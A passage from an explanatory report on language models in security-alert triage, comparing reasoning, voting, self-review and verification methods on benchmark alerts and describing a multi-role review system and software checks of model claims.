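Most of that gain may have come from the training rather than the reasoning. Khanna and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to give a label with no explanation. That copy's published precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 83%, if the full test set has the same share of malicious alerts (roughly 60%) as a sample of 1,000 they describe.

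At the strictest confidence setting, the reasoning model recognised 64.8% of benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for the model that gave only labels. However, 9.2% of the alerts the reasoning model called benign were malicious, compared with 1.7% for the label-only model. At a looser setting, the label-only model recognised 75.6% of benign alerts, and 10.8% of its benign labels were wrong.

Reasoning also made the confidence score unreliable. After a model has written "the detection is malicious", it will almost certainly choose the label "malicious", whether or not that is right, so the label's probability no longer indicates how likely it is to be correct. Khanna and colleagues had to train a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label and estimate whether the label was right. A model without this training gave nearly the same confidence to every label, and no benign alerts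 passed the strictest threshold.

Larger general models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on the sample of 1,000 alerts. When it labelled an alert malicious, it was right 96% of the time, but it detected only 47% of the malicious alerts.

Reasoning can be short and still useful. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 10 to 15 reasoning steps for each alert, then kept the three to five that most influenced the probability of the correct label. Models trained on the short versions were 4.1 percentage points more accurate than with long chains of thought, and they answered faster. But selecting the steps required knowing the correct label, so the result supports trimming training examples and doesn't show that a prompt for shorter reasoning would work as well.

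### Voting, refining and verifying

Three well-known methods add a check after the model has reasoned. All three were tested on general tasks, with models from 2022 and 2023.

Self-consistency means running the same question through a model many times, with some randomness so that its reasoning varies, and choosing the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that using 40 attempts per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

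Suppose that three attempts are independent and each is right with probability p. Then:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This gives 0.90 when p is 0.8, but only 0.35 when p is 0.4. Voting makes a model more consistent, even when it is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can still work at p = 0.3 if the wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities. This can happen with maths problems, but triage has only two answers, so all the wrong votes for an alert go to the same one. The attempts also share a model and often the same gap in the evidence, so they aren't really independent.

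Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its answer. In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), *Self-Refine*, the procedure is:

```
draft = model(task)
repeat up to 4 times:
    feedback = model(task, draft)
    if feedback finds nothing to fix: stop
    draft = model(task, all earlier drafts and feedback)
```

Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains were largest for tasks such as improving a chatbot's reply or including up to 30 required words in a sentence. In maths, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on maths answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain was over 5%. So the model could sometimes correct mistakes but had trouble finding them. Mistakes in triage are also hard to find, because a wrong decision can come with a neat explanation.

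Chain-of-Verification turns the check into separate questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a new prompt without seeing the draft, so it can't copy a mistake from it. On short biographies by Llama 65B, an automatic accuracy score rose from 55.9 to 60.8 with the joint version and 63.7 with the factored one. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4.

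The method works when the model knows a fact but doesn't use it in a longer answer. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked a model for lists of people, such as politicians born in a certain city, about 17% of the names were right. When they turned each name into a separate question, the model answered about 70% correctly. A question like "Which protocol has the number 139?" might correct a traffic explanation in the same way. But the model can't find out by questioning itself whether bkp-01 has a job scheduled for 02:00. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later version that answers the questions from retrieved documents and flags claims it can't verify.

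### Five approaches on the same 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026) tested these three methods in ALERT-BENCH, their replay of a simulated company's activity through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. They counted an alert as an attack if it matched an event that the dataset's creators had labeled as part of one, and they did not give the model these labels.

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an attacker guessing the names of folders on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. The other five came from service scanning and an attempt to gain administrator rights. The most common benign alerts were successful email logins.

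GPT-4.1 handled every alert with Direct-Prompt, the single-pass method, and with four other approaches. ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next one. Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a vote. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification investigate, decide and then review the decision in the same context. The published scores imply these counts:

| Approach | Maximum searches | Attacks caught (of 225) | Attacks missed | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
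|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 3 | 134 | 40.4% | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 5 | 109 | 51.6% | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 15 (3 × 5) | 103 | 54.2% | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 110 | 51.1% | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 10 | 67 | 70.2% | 69 | 0.371 |

The simplest approach did best and used the fewest tokens, at 5,075 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used 33,438, more than six times as many, and caught half as many attacks. Self-Consistency raised few false alarms but missed more attacks than ReAct, as the voting formula predicts for alerts that the model usually gets wrong.

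Tsegai and colleagues also recorded the decisions before and after each review, so the effect of the review itself is clear:

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Right decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

The two reviews failed in different ways. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, yet it caught slightly fewer attacks. Chain-of-Verification changed decisions about equally in both directions, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 before the review to 67 after it.

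### Empty searches and early dismissals

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. This table gives the share of attack alerts that three of the approaches dismissed:

| Approach | No search returned records | At least one search returned records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

If a model searches for other logins by a user and finds none, that result is useful evidence about the user, provided the search was correct. But the search may have used the wrong name, time window or record type.

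In this experiment, an empty search result was almost no help in separating attacks from benign alerts. Across the five approaches, the model made 1,148 dismissals without finding any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. This is nearly the same as the share of attacks in the whole sample, 18.0%. Dismissing such alerts can still look successful because the other 937 dismissals were correct.

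More searching often led to more empty results. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty ones. This doesn't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals, because some attacks may leave fewer related records and also be harder to recognise. But a comparison with Direct-Prompt suggests that the searches matter. On the 120 attack alerts for which both approaches found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. However, ReAct more often ended up without any records.

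The model didn't investigate more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. A careful analyst would, because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25% in any approach, and in four of the five, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

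When checking a false alert about the backup server, the model might search for other events involving "backup-01", find none because the machine is called bkp-01, and dismiss the alert. The dismissal would be correct, but the search would provide no evidence for it. The model would also have dismissed the alert if an intruder had been using the machine.

### Why self-review can fail

The base-rate problem in detecting attacks also applies to finding errors. When most decisions are already right, a review can introduce more errors than it corrects. Before its review, Self-Refine had made 117 wrong decisions and 1,130 right ones. It then changed 14% of the wrong decisions and 7% of the right ones. It was therefore about twice as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but there were nearly ten times as many right decisions. Even a review that corrected 80% of the errors and changed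 only 10% of the right decisions would have fixed 94 mistakes and introduced 113.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model also retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. An instruction to find faults may encourage such changes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which wording and bias in the review process led models to replace correct answers with wrong ones. It also cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful self-correction from a model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

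Models also have trouble recognising their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models corrected an error less often in their own earlier text than when the same error appeared in text from someone else. They corrected it more often when the researchers added a word such as "But" or "However" after the error, so they had the knowledge to correct it but didn't use it. In the backup example, a model might question the claim about six passwords in a colleague's report but accept it in its own observations.

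Models sometimes detect a mistake without correcting it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning that contained planted errors and corrections, but the models often repeated errors they had detected. Practice on artificial errors transferred poorly to the errors the models made themselves.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the middle of models' reasoning, and every model recovered from some of them without prompting. All except R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Training models to reason at length may therefore make self-correction more reliable. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes research by Li in which stronger models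 corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because the errors they still made were harder to fix. So although better models will make fewer mistakes, they won't necessarily be better at catching the ones that remain.

### What ALERT-BENCH leaves undecided

Tsegai and colleagues tested the five approaches only on GPT-4.1, which doesn't go through a long reasoning phase before it answers. Models trained to reason at length first might search more thoroughly or review their decisions more carefully. There appear to be no published results for these five approaches with the leading models of late 2026. The experiment also ran each approach only once per alert, so it didn't measure how much the decisions would vary between runs.

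The form of Chain-of-Verification also matters. Tsegai and colleagues tested a review in the same context as the original decision, while Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results when they hid the draft, as the factored version does. The poor score in the first study therefore doesn't show how well the factored version would perform.

The methods had different search limits, from three searches for Direct-Prompt to 15 for Self-Consistency. Tsegai and colleagues treat these limits as part of each method's design, and no method used its full allowance on average. Still, the ranking can't separate the effect of voting or reviewing from the effect of searching more. The counts of repaired and broken decisions are more reliable on this point, because they compare decisions on the same alerts immediately before and after the review.

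All the alerts in the comparison came from one simulated company over four days, and the attack alerts were very similar. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign alerts in the sample. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have an F1 of 0.99, far above any of the five approaches. This pattern was not available to the model, and the program would do much worse on a network where broken links and faulty software trigger the same rules. Still, the missed attacks are mostly repeated failures to recognise web scanning, and the five attack alerts from other stages are too few to show how self-review would affect them.

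## Which of the model's claims can ordinary software check?

Ordinary software can check most of the facts a model cites about a flow, but rarely the conclusion the model draws from them. A program can recompute a duration or look up a protocol number, but no database records what the sender intended. In the eX-NIDS experiments, adding looked-up facts to the prompt doubled GPT-4's share of fully correct explanations. Llama 3 70B also got more facts right, but its reasoning improved little.

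### Facts and judgements

These kinds of claim have a definite answer:

| Kind of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Field value | The server sent 295 bytes | Compare with the record |
| Protocol number | Protocol 17 is UDP | Look it up in the official list |
| Flag bits | A flag value of 18 means SYN and ACK | Add the fixed values: 2 + 16 = 18 |
| Unit conversion | 90,000 milliseconds is 15 minutes | Divide by 60,000: it is 1.5 minutes |
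| Address ownership | The address belongs to a cloud provider | Query the internet address registry |
| Past connections | The two machines exchanged traffic yesterday | Search the connection log |

Ordinary software can't check the model's claims about intent. It can partly check whether a scan was authorised if the organisation keeps a list of approved scanners, but the list doesn't show who is using an approved machine today. Software can check some attack types but not others. It can test for a SYN flood because the flood consists of packets with a particular flag. "Reconnaissance" describes a purpose, and software can't confirm it from the connections alone because the same connections could come from an attacker or an inventory tool.

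### Checking four claims about one flow

A claim-by-claim check has four steps:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims.
2. Look up or recompute each one.
3. Mark it as supported, contradicted or unknown.
4. Return the results to the model before accepting its verdict.

Take the Zeek record from the start, in which an internal machine made a small web request that lasted 0.254 seconds. Suppose that a model calls it an attack and gives these reasons:

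| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine sent 77 bytes and received 295 | Both values match the record | Supported |
| The reply arrived at 9,300 bytes per second | 295 / 0.254 = about 1,160 bytes per second; 9,300 is roughly the rate in bits | Contradicted |
| The machine had never contacted this server before | The log shows no earlier connection, but it covers only seven days | Unknown |
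| The request was malware asking for instructions | Nothing in the record shows the purpose | Unknown |

Only the byte counts pass verification, and they are just as consistent with an update check. The software can reject the verdict for relying on a contradicted claim, but it can't determine whether the byte counts justify a new verdict.

Splitting the explanation into claims is the least dependable step. A phrase like "an unusually fast reply from an unfamiliar server" contains two claims and no numbers, and a language model doing the splitting can skip or reword them. It is safer to have the model write each fact in a fixed form that a program can read directly, such as `{"field":"resp_bytes","value":295}`. The program should then build the final explanation from the checked facts, because any free text beside them could contain unchecked claims.

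These checks also miss omissions. In the earlier example of the storage device, a model could report six failed logins at five-minute intervals, leave out the expired password and conclude that someone was guessing passwords. Every claim about the logins would pass. Software can reduce this risk by listing the log lines that the explanation didn't use, but someone still has to decide which of them matter.

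### Looking facts up before the model answers

Houssel and colleagues look the facts up first and add them to the prompt. Their software, the Prompt Augmenter, adds three kinds of information to a flow that a detector has flagged:

- a definition of each field, including its unit
- the names of the protocols that the record identifies by number
- the location and reputation of the addresses, and earlier malicious connections that involved them

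Flow fields have fixed names and values, so an ordinary database query finds the right entries. Adding these entries increased the average prompt from 461 to 2,308 tokens, and Llama 3 70B took 6 seconds per explanation instead of 4.

The two experts who graded the explanations of 50 malicious flows counted one as correct only if every argument in it was correct. Feature consistency means using the record's values properly, and factual consistency means avoiding false or invented information. These are the shares of explanations that passed:

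| Model | Measure | Basic prompt | With the Prompt Augmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Correct explanation | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | Feature consistency | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Factual consistency | 78% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct explanation | 26% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | Feature consistency | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual consistency | 42% | 90% |

Factual accuracy improved in both models, but reasoning clearly improved only in GPT-4. Llama 3's reasoning score rose from 26% to 36%, a difference of five explanations, which could be chance. With the Prompt Augmenter, at least 27 of Llama 3's 50 explanations had no factual errors but still contained a wrong argument.

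This is probably because a model only has to copy a looked-up fact, but to make an argument it must also work out what the fact implies. Both models received the five previous connections for each flow, but only GPT-4 used them. This history may have made the task easier than it would be in a SOC, because a list of earlier malicious connections from the same address is a strong hint. The hint would be misleading if a detector had wrongly flagged those connections.

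GPT-4 misreads the flags and the duration even in the printed example with the added facts. The prompt defined these fields, but no software decoded the flags or tested the duration, though doing so would take a line or two of code.

In the same explanation, GPT-4 correctly noted that the minimum and maximum time to live were both 63, but called this typical of direct attacks or scans. Packets in an ordinary connection also usually follow the same route and arrive with the same value. A check against the record would confirm the number but miss the bad inference.

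### Confirming the label with other evidence

Software can also give the model evidence about the label itself. In *IDS-Agent* (2024), an early system by Li, Xiang and colleagues, a language model chose which tools to use on a traffic record, including trained classifiers, a library of security documents and a memory of earlier cases. The model then combined the results into a label and an explanation.

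IDS-Agent had an F1 of 0.97 on one dataset of smart-device traffic and 0.75 on another, and it caught 61% of attacks of previously unknown types. It scored higher than the methods its developers compared it with. But a classifier only provides a second prediction of the label. If the classifier has learned a shortcut from its training data, the language model may write a convincing explanation for the classifier's mistake.

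Searching for more evidence can improve the verdict. *I²C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to ask useful questions about an alert. Other models answered them by querying packet captures and a read-only database of hosts, network segments, detection rules and past alerts. On infiltration traffic, the full process reached an F1 of 0.731, compared with 0.515 when the model decided in one step from the initial evidence. Another model also reviewed each verdict, so the lookups may not account for the whole gain.

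*Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a model investigating denial-of-service attacks to quote its evidence. Traffic counters first detect a surge, and a sample of packets identifies the main protocol and the likely victim. Software then extracts details from a packet capture into a short text, and the model must include an exact quotation from that text in each piece of evidence.

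Fixed rules also limit the label. If most of the traffic is TCP, for example, the model can choose only a SYN flood, an ACK flood, an attack called HTTP/2 Rapid Reset or "unknown". Chen and colleagues used OpenPangu-7B and replayed attacks for 15 minutes. The model labelled six of the ten incidents they list correctly. These are some of the results:

| Evidence in the capture | Actual attack | Model's label | Confidence |
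|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% of packets had only the SYN flag | SYN flood | SYN flood | 0.75 |
| 97.7% of packets had only the ACK flag | ACK flood | SYN flood | 0.95 |
| Database fields such as "ServerName" | MSSQL reflection | MSSQL reflection | 0.92 |
| Database fields such as "ServerName" | MSSQL reflection | Other reflection | 0.93 |

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests in the victim's name so that other servers flood the victim with replies. The model gave the two MSSQL incidents different labels even though they contained nearly the same evidence. The average confidence was 0.92 for the four wrong labels and 0.87 for the six right ones, so a confidence threshold would not have removed the errors.

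### Why a linked source may not support the claim

The ACK flood had the right evidence and the wrong label. A quotation rule can't prevent this, because the model can copy "97.7%" exactly and still draw the opposite conclusion. A check of a linked source has to answer three questions:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it contain the value or text that the model cites?
- Does that value or text support the claim?

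A text search can answer the first two questions. Software can answer the third only if someone has defined what counts as support. A developer could require that most packets in a SYN flood carry the SYN flag without ACK, and that rule would have rejected the label. Nobody can write such a rule for a claim like "the attacker was preparing to steal data".

The difference between linking a claim to a source and having a source that supports it matters for systems that attach sources to everything they write. Cognitive SOC, a 2025 system by Sheikhi, Kostakos and Lovén, uses several models to produce incident narratives backed by evidence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of evidence-grounded security work. For any such system, the share of claims with a link is easy to count, but it could reach 100% even if half the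 links pointed to irrelevant records. A better test would have people read a random sample of claims and their sources and count how many claims the sources support.

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on language-model agents for security and found that only 11% reported a hallucination rate. *Evidence-First Retrieval Augmented Generation with Claim Repair for Security Operations Center Workflows* (Taysi, Yilmaz and colleagues) warns that a system can retrieve documents and still make confident claims that the documents barely support, and adds a step to repair such claims. Tsegai and colleagues also have a separate model check claims against a record of the collected evidence as part of its review.

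### When the lookup is out of date or incomplete

A lookup can return correct information that describes the wrong time. The example flow in eX-NIDS dates from 2018, but the paper used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. If the address's reputation was looked up during the experiment, the result described the address more than five years after the attack. Threat lists change daily, so a useful check must record when the address was on the list and compare that with the time of the flow.

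Shared addresses cause a similar problem even when the list is current. In the eX-NIDS example, the address's bad reputation may have come from another cloud customer. One address can also serve many websites, so a listing may be correct for one of them but irrelevant to the flow. The software should therefore return the address's owner, the reason for the listing and its dates instead of the single word "malicious".

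Missing logs are harder to notice because an empty result can look like an answer. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) gives an example of this problem. In its demonstration, an employee's account tried to reach a finance database it had never used. GPT-4 proposed two attacks and a harmless misconfiguration as possible explanations, and software compared each with a 50-machine model of the network.

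The software rejected the harmless explanation because it found no service or scheduled task linked to that user. But the inventory could have been incomplete, so "unknown" would have been a better result. The software accepted credential theft because a network path existed and the user's group had the necessary permissions, which would also be true for a legitimate login. An attacker had stolen the account in this invented scenario, so the answer was right, but the checks did not establish it.

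A control search can help distinguish between nothing happening and nothing being recorded. Before accepting a claim that a machine made no other connections, the software can check whether the log contains any records from that machine in the same period. If it contains none, the machine may have been inactive, but the search may also have used the wrong name or the logging may have failed. The claim should stay unknown until someone finds out which.

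### Models question alarms more than all-clears

Models can also rely too heavily on a tool, especially when it reports no problem. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this on program code instead of network traffic. Models were asked to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and given notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. The model could check either claim by reading the function.

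False all-clears did more damage than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 64% of vulnerable functions when given false all-clears, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. For two other models, glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, detection fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations and sometimes improved it, because the model examined the line in question and found the check.

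In its normal answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false all-clears. This difference came mostly from whether the model checked the claim. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim in a separate request, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false all-clears. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Linking a claim to its source may therefore help little unless the model is told to compare them.

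Telling the model to treat all-clears as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points in the first test but by only 7 points in a repeat, a gain that could have been chance. Checking each claim separately and listing the refuted ones worked better. On new functions with false all-clears, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

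Triage tools also produce all-clears, such as "no malware found" or "address not on the blocklist". Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on network alerts, but the problem could be worse there. A model can read a whole function and see that a check is missing, whereas a flow record often contains nothing that could refute a false all-clear. The tool should at least report a specific result, such as "not on this list as of 3 December" instead of "clean", because an unlisted address could still be malicious.

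### Having the model write a detection rule

Another approach is to have the model write a rule for a signature detector instead of judging each flow. Software can test the rule on recorded traffic, and the detector can then apply it to live traffic without the model. This is a possible rule for Suricata, one of the detectors used in SIABench:

```
alert tcp any any -> $HOME_NET 22 (msg:"Many SSH attempts";
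  flags:S; threshold:type both, track by_src, count 20, seconds 60;
  sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The rule raises an alert if one address sends at least 20 connection requests within a minute to port 22, which the remote login service SSH normally uses. `$HOME_NET` stands for the organisation's own addresses.

Suppose the model put the 22 on the wrong side of the arrow. The rule would still be valid, but it would look for requests from port 22, which ordinary SSH clients don't send. Running it on a recording of a password-guessing attack would produce no alerts, which would expose the mistake. Running the correct version on a week of normal traffic might show that a backup job triggers it every night. The team could then raise the limit or exempt the backup server.

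In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied how good such rules are. Their system gave models descriptions of known vulnerabilities and, where available, exploit code. It passed each rule to the detector's compiler and returned any errors to the model. Models with at least 70 billion parameters consistently wrote valid rules, while those with 4 billion or fewer rarely produced usable ones.

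Although the rules had valid syntax, ten experts found them only partly deployable because they were often too general. Logical errors appeared in 12% of the cases. The experts preferred to use the models for drafting and checking rules. The sample is small, but the result fits the SSH example. A compiler can confirm that a detector will accept a rule, but not that the rule will catch the attack.

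In *MA-IDS* (Islam and Jaimes, 2026), when the model misclassifies a labelled flow, a second model turns the mistake into a readable rule, and the system adds relevant rules to later prompts. Macro-F1 rose from 17% to 89.75% on one dataset and from 4.96% to 85.22% on another, which is close to a conventional classifier. But the language model still applies the rules and can apply them incorrectly, whereas Suricata applies a rule the same way every time.

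Tests on recorded traffic have limits too. A rule that matches the attacker's address will catch every attack in the recording but fail as soon as the address changes, so the team should also test it on a separate attack. The recording of normal traffic must be long enough to reveal rare false alarms. Even a correct rule will raise alerts about benign activity, such as authorised scans.

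## Does a separate reviewer catch what the first model got wrong?

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 40% of attacks, and that an alert reaches an analyst if either of them escalates it. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If their errors are identical, they still miss 40% together, and the second reviewer adds only cost. Most real pairs fall in between. If m is each reviewer's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their errors (0 for independent, 1 for identical), then:

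share missed by both = m² + φ × m(1 − m)

With m at 0.4 and φ at 0.5, the pair misses 28%.

A second reviewer also raises false alarms of its own. Take 10,000 alerts, 100 of them from attacks, and suppose that each reviewer wrongly escalates 5% of the benign ones:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 495 |
| Either can escalate, identical errors | 60 | 495 |
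| Either can escalate, independent errors | 84 | 965 |
| Both must escalate, independent errors | 36 | 25 |

Even with fully independent errors, the second reviewer adds about 20 false alarms for every extra attack it catches.

### Five investigations of the same attacks

The five single-model approaches in ALERT-BENCH give a real example of overlapping errors, because Tsegai and colleagues ran them all on GPT-4.1 with the same alerts and search tools. The published miss rates also show what to expect if the errors had been independent, or had overlapped as much as possible:

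| Of 225 attack alerts | Independent errors | Actual result | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all five | 9 | 26 | 91 |
| Caught by all five | 4 | 32 | 67 |
| Caught by at least one | 216 | 199 | 134 |

The errors overlapped more than they would by chance, but much less than they could have. The same model often caught an attack in one investigation and missed it in another, depending on how it searched and reviewed.

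A SOC could run all five approaches and escalate an alert if any of them did. This would catch 199 attacks, or 88%, but also escalate 143 benign alerts. The F1 would be 0.70, below the 0.744 that Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, scored on its own. The false alarms barely overlapped, since the five approaches' 153 wrong escalations fell on 143 different alerts. To benefit from running several approaches, the SOC needs a way to decide which of their answers the evidence supports.

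### How AIDA divides the work

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to do this. It relies on independent review, in which the reviewer works in a separate context and sees the evidence and the proposed answer but not the reasoning behind it. An investigation has five steps:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests searches.
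2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search in the SIEM. It records whether the search returned records, returned nothing or failed.
3. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to an answer. It calls the alert an attack or benign, cites the evidence and gives a confidence from 0 to 1.
4. The Adversary, also a language model, checks whether the cited facts appear in the evidence. It then points out evidence that contradicts the answer or names information that is missing, and rates the strength of its challenge.
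5. The Judge, a third language model role, reads the answer, the challenge and the evidence. It escalates the alert, dismisses it or asks for specific further evidence. An investigation can have up to three rounds.

The system records everything in an append-only ledger, so it can add entries but never change or delete them. If the Strategist changes its answer in a later round, its first answer stays in the ledger along with the evidence it had at the time. An analyst can therefore check what evidence the model had when it made a claim.

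The Judge must have concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss an alert only if there is a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

### A 0.95-confidence accusation

Tsegai and colleagues describe one investigation of an alert about a user, rebecca.blake, logging in to a mail server from an internal address. The detector had rated the alert 3 out of 15 for severity. The Strategist found seven successful logins to the account within three minutes, concluded that a script was probably responsible, and called the alert an attack with a confidence of 0.95. It also matched the logins to "Valid Accounts", a standard name for attacks that use real account details.

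The Adversary rated its challenge at 0.85. It found no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and noted that a mail program reconnecting to the server would produce the same pattern. It added that every successful login matches "Valid Accounts", so the match is not evidence of an attack. The Judge accepted the challenge and dismissed the alert, which was in fact benign.

The Adversary and the Judge had no new records. They corrected the mistake by comparing the accusation with the evidence already in the ledger. Hiding the Strategist's reasoning may have helped, because the Adversary didn't start from the theory that a script was involved.

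However, the evidence didn't prove that the logins were harmless. An intruder who had stolen the password and controlled a machine inside the company could have left the same seven records. The Judge was right partly because its instructions require evidence for an accusation. That rule works well for this type of alert because all 433 in the sample were benign.

### What the review corrected

On the full set of 1,247 alerts, AIDA had an F1 of 0.958 and a false-negative rate of 3.1%, compared with 0.744 and 40.4% for Direct-Prompt. It escalated 18.4% of the alerts, close to the 18.0% that came from attacks. An average alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109. At that rate, the research centre in Illinois, which has 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, would pay about $2,600 to $14,600 a day.

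The Judge reversed the Strategist's answer on 31 alerts and was right every time. In all 31 cases, the Strategist had called a benign alert an attack. Combining this with the final scores shows how well the Strategist did before the review:

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA's Strategist, before review | AIDA's Judge, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (of 225) | 134 | 218 | 218 |
| Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | 1 | 43 | 12 |
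| F1 | 0.744 | 0.897 | 0.958 |

The review by the Adversary and the Judge removed 31 of the Strategist's 43 false alarms but didn't correct any of its seven missed attacks. The Strategist had already caught all 218 attacks that the system detected. About 70% of the gain in F1 over Direct-Prompt came before the review. The option to ask for more evidence didn't contribute to the gain, because every GPT-4.1 investigation ended in the first round.

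Removing false alarms is still valuable, especially on a real network, where a larger share of alerts is benign. If a network produced 24,000 benign alerts a day and the error rates stayed the same, the Strategist alone would wrongly escalate about 1,010 of them, and the full system about 280. Direct-Prompt would wrongly escalate only about 23, but it would miss far more attacks.

AIDA's recall also depends heavily on web scanning. It caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the other five attack alerts. Its F1 is still below the 0.99 achieved by the simple program that escalates every alert from the two web server rules.

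### Which roles matter

Tsegai and colleagues tested versions of AIDA with fewer roles on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks. The published scores imply these counts:

| Roles | Who decides | Attacks caught | Benign alerts escalated | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
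| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | Judge | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone scored 0.035 lower in F1 than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.093, so the difference could be due to chance.

Removing the Judge lowered F1 by 0.057, a statistically significant drop (0.008 to 0.131). But this test also gave the final decision to the Adversary, whose job was to find faults. It therefore shows that the Adversary shouldn't make the final decision, but is weaker evidence on whether a Judge improves on the Strategist alone.

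Adding the Adversary to the Strategist and the Judge did not significantly improve F1 (an increase of 0.006, −0.020 to 0.061), and it more than doubled the number of tokens. The system raised three fewer false alarms but also caught two fewer attacks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but on this evidence a SOC that worries most about missed attacks has little reason to add the Adversary.

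On the full set, the Judge reversed every answer that the Adversary challenged with a strength of at least 0.8 and upheld the rest, which all had a strength of 0.2 or less. A fixed rule that reversed any answer challenged with a strength above 0.5 would have made the same 1,247 decisions. Testing such a rule would show whether the Judge needs to be a language model.

### Better searches or better instructions?

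The Strategist caught 84 more attacks than Direct-Prompt using the same model and search tools, partly because its searches were more successful. It found at least one record for every attack alert, and only 10 of its 225 attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, compared with between 97 and 208 for the five simpler approaches. AIDA also searched more before dismissing an alert (4.8 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.3), while the simpler approaches searched about as much in both cases.

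Better searches probably explain only part of the gain. When Direct-Prompt found at least one record, it escalated 72.4% of attack alerts. If it had found records every time and kept that rate, it would have caught about 163 attacks, or 29 more than it did. That would leave 55 of the 84 extra attacks the Strategist caught unexplained. This estimate is rough because the alerts with no records may have been harder in other ways.

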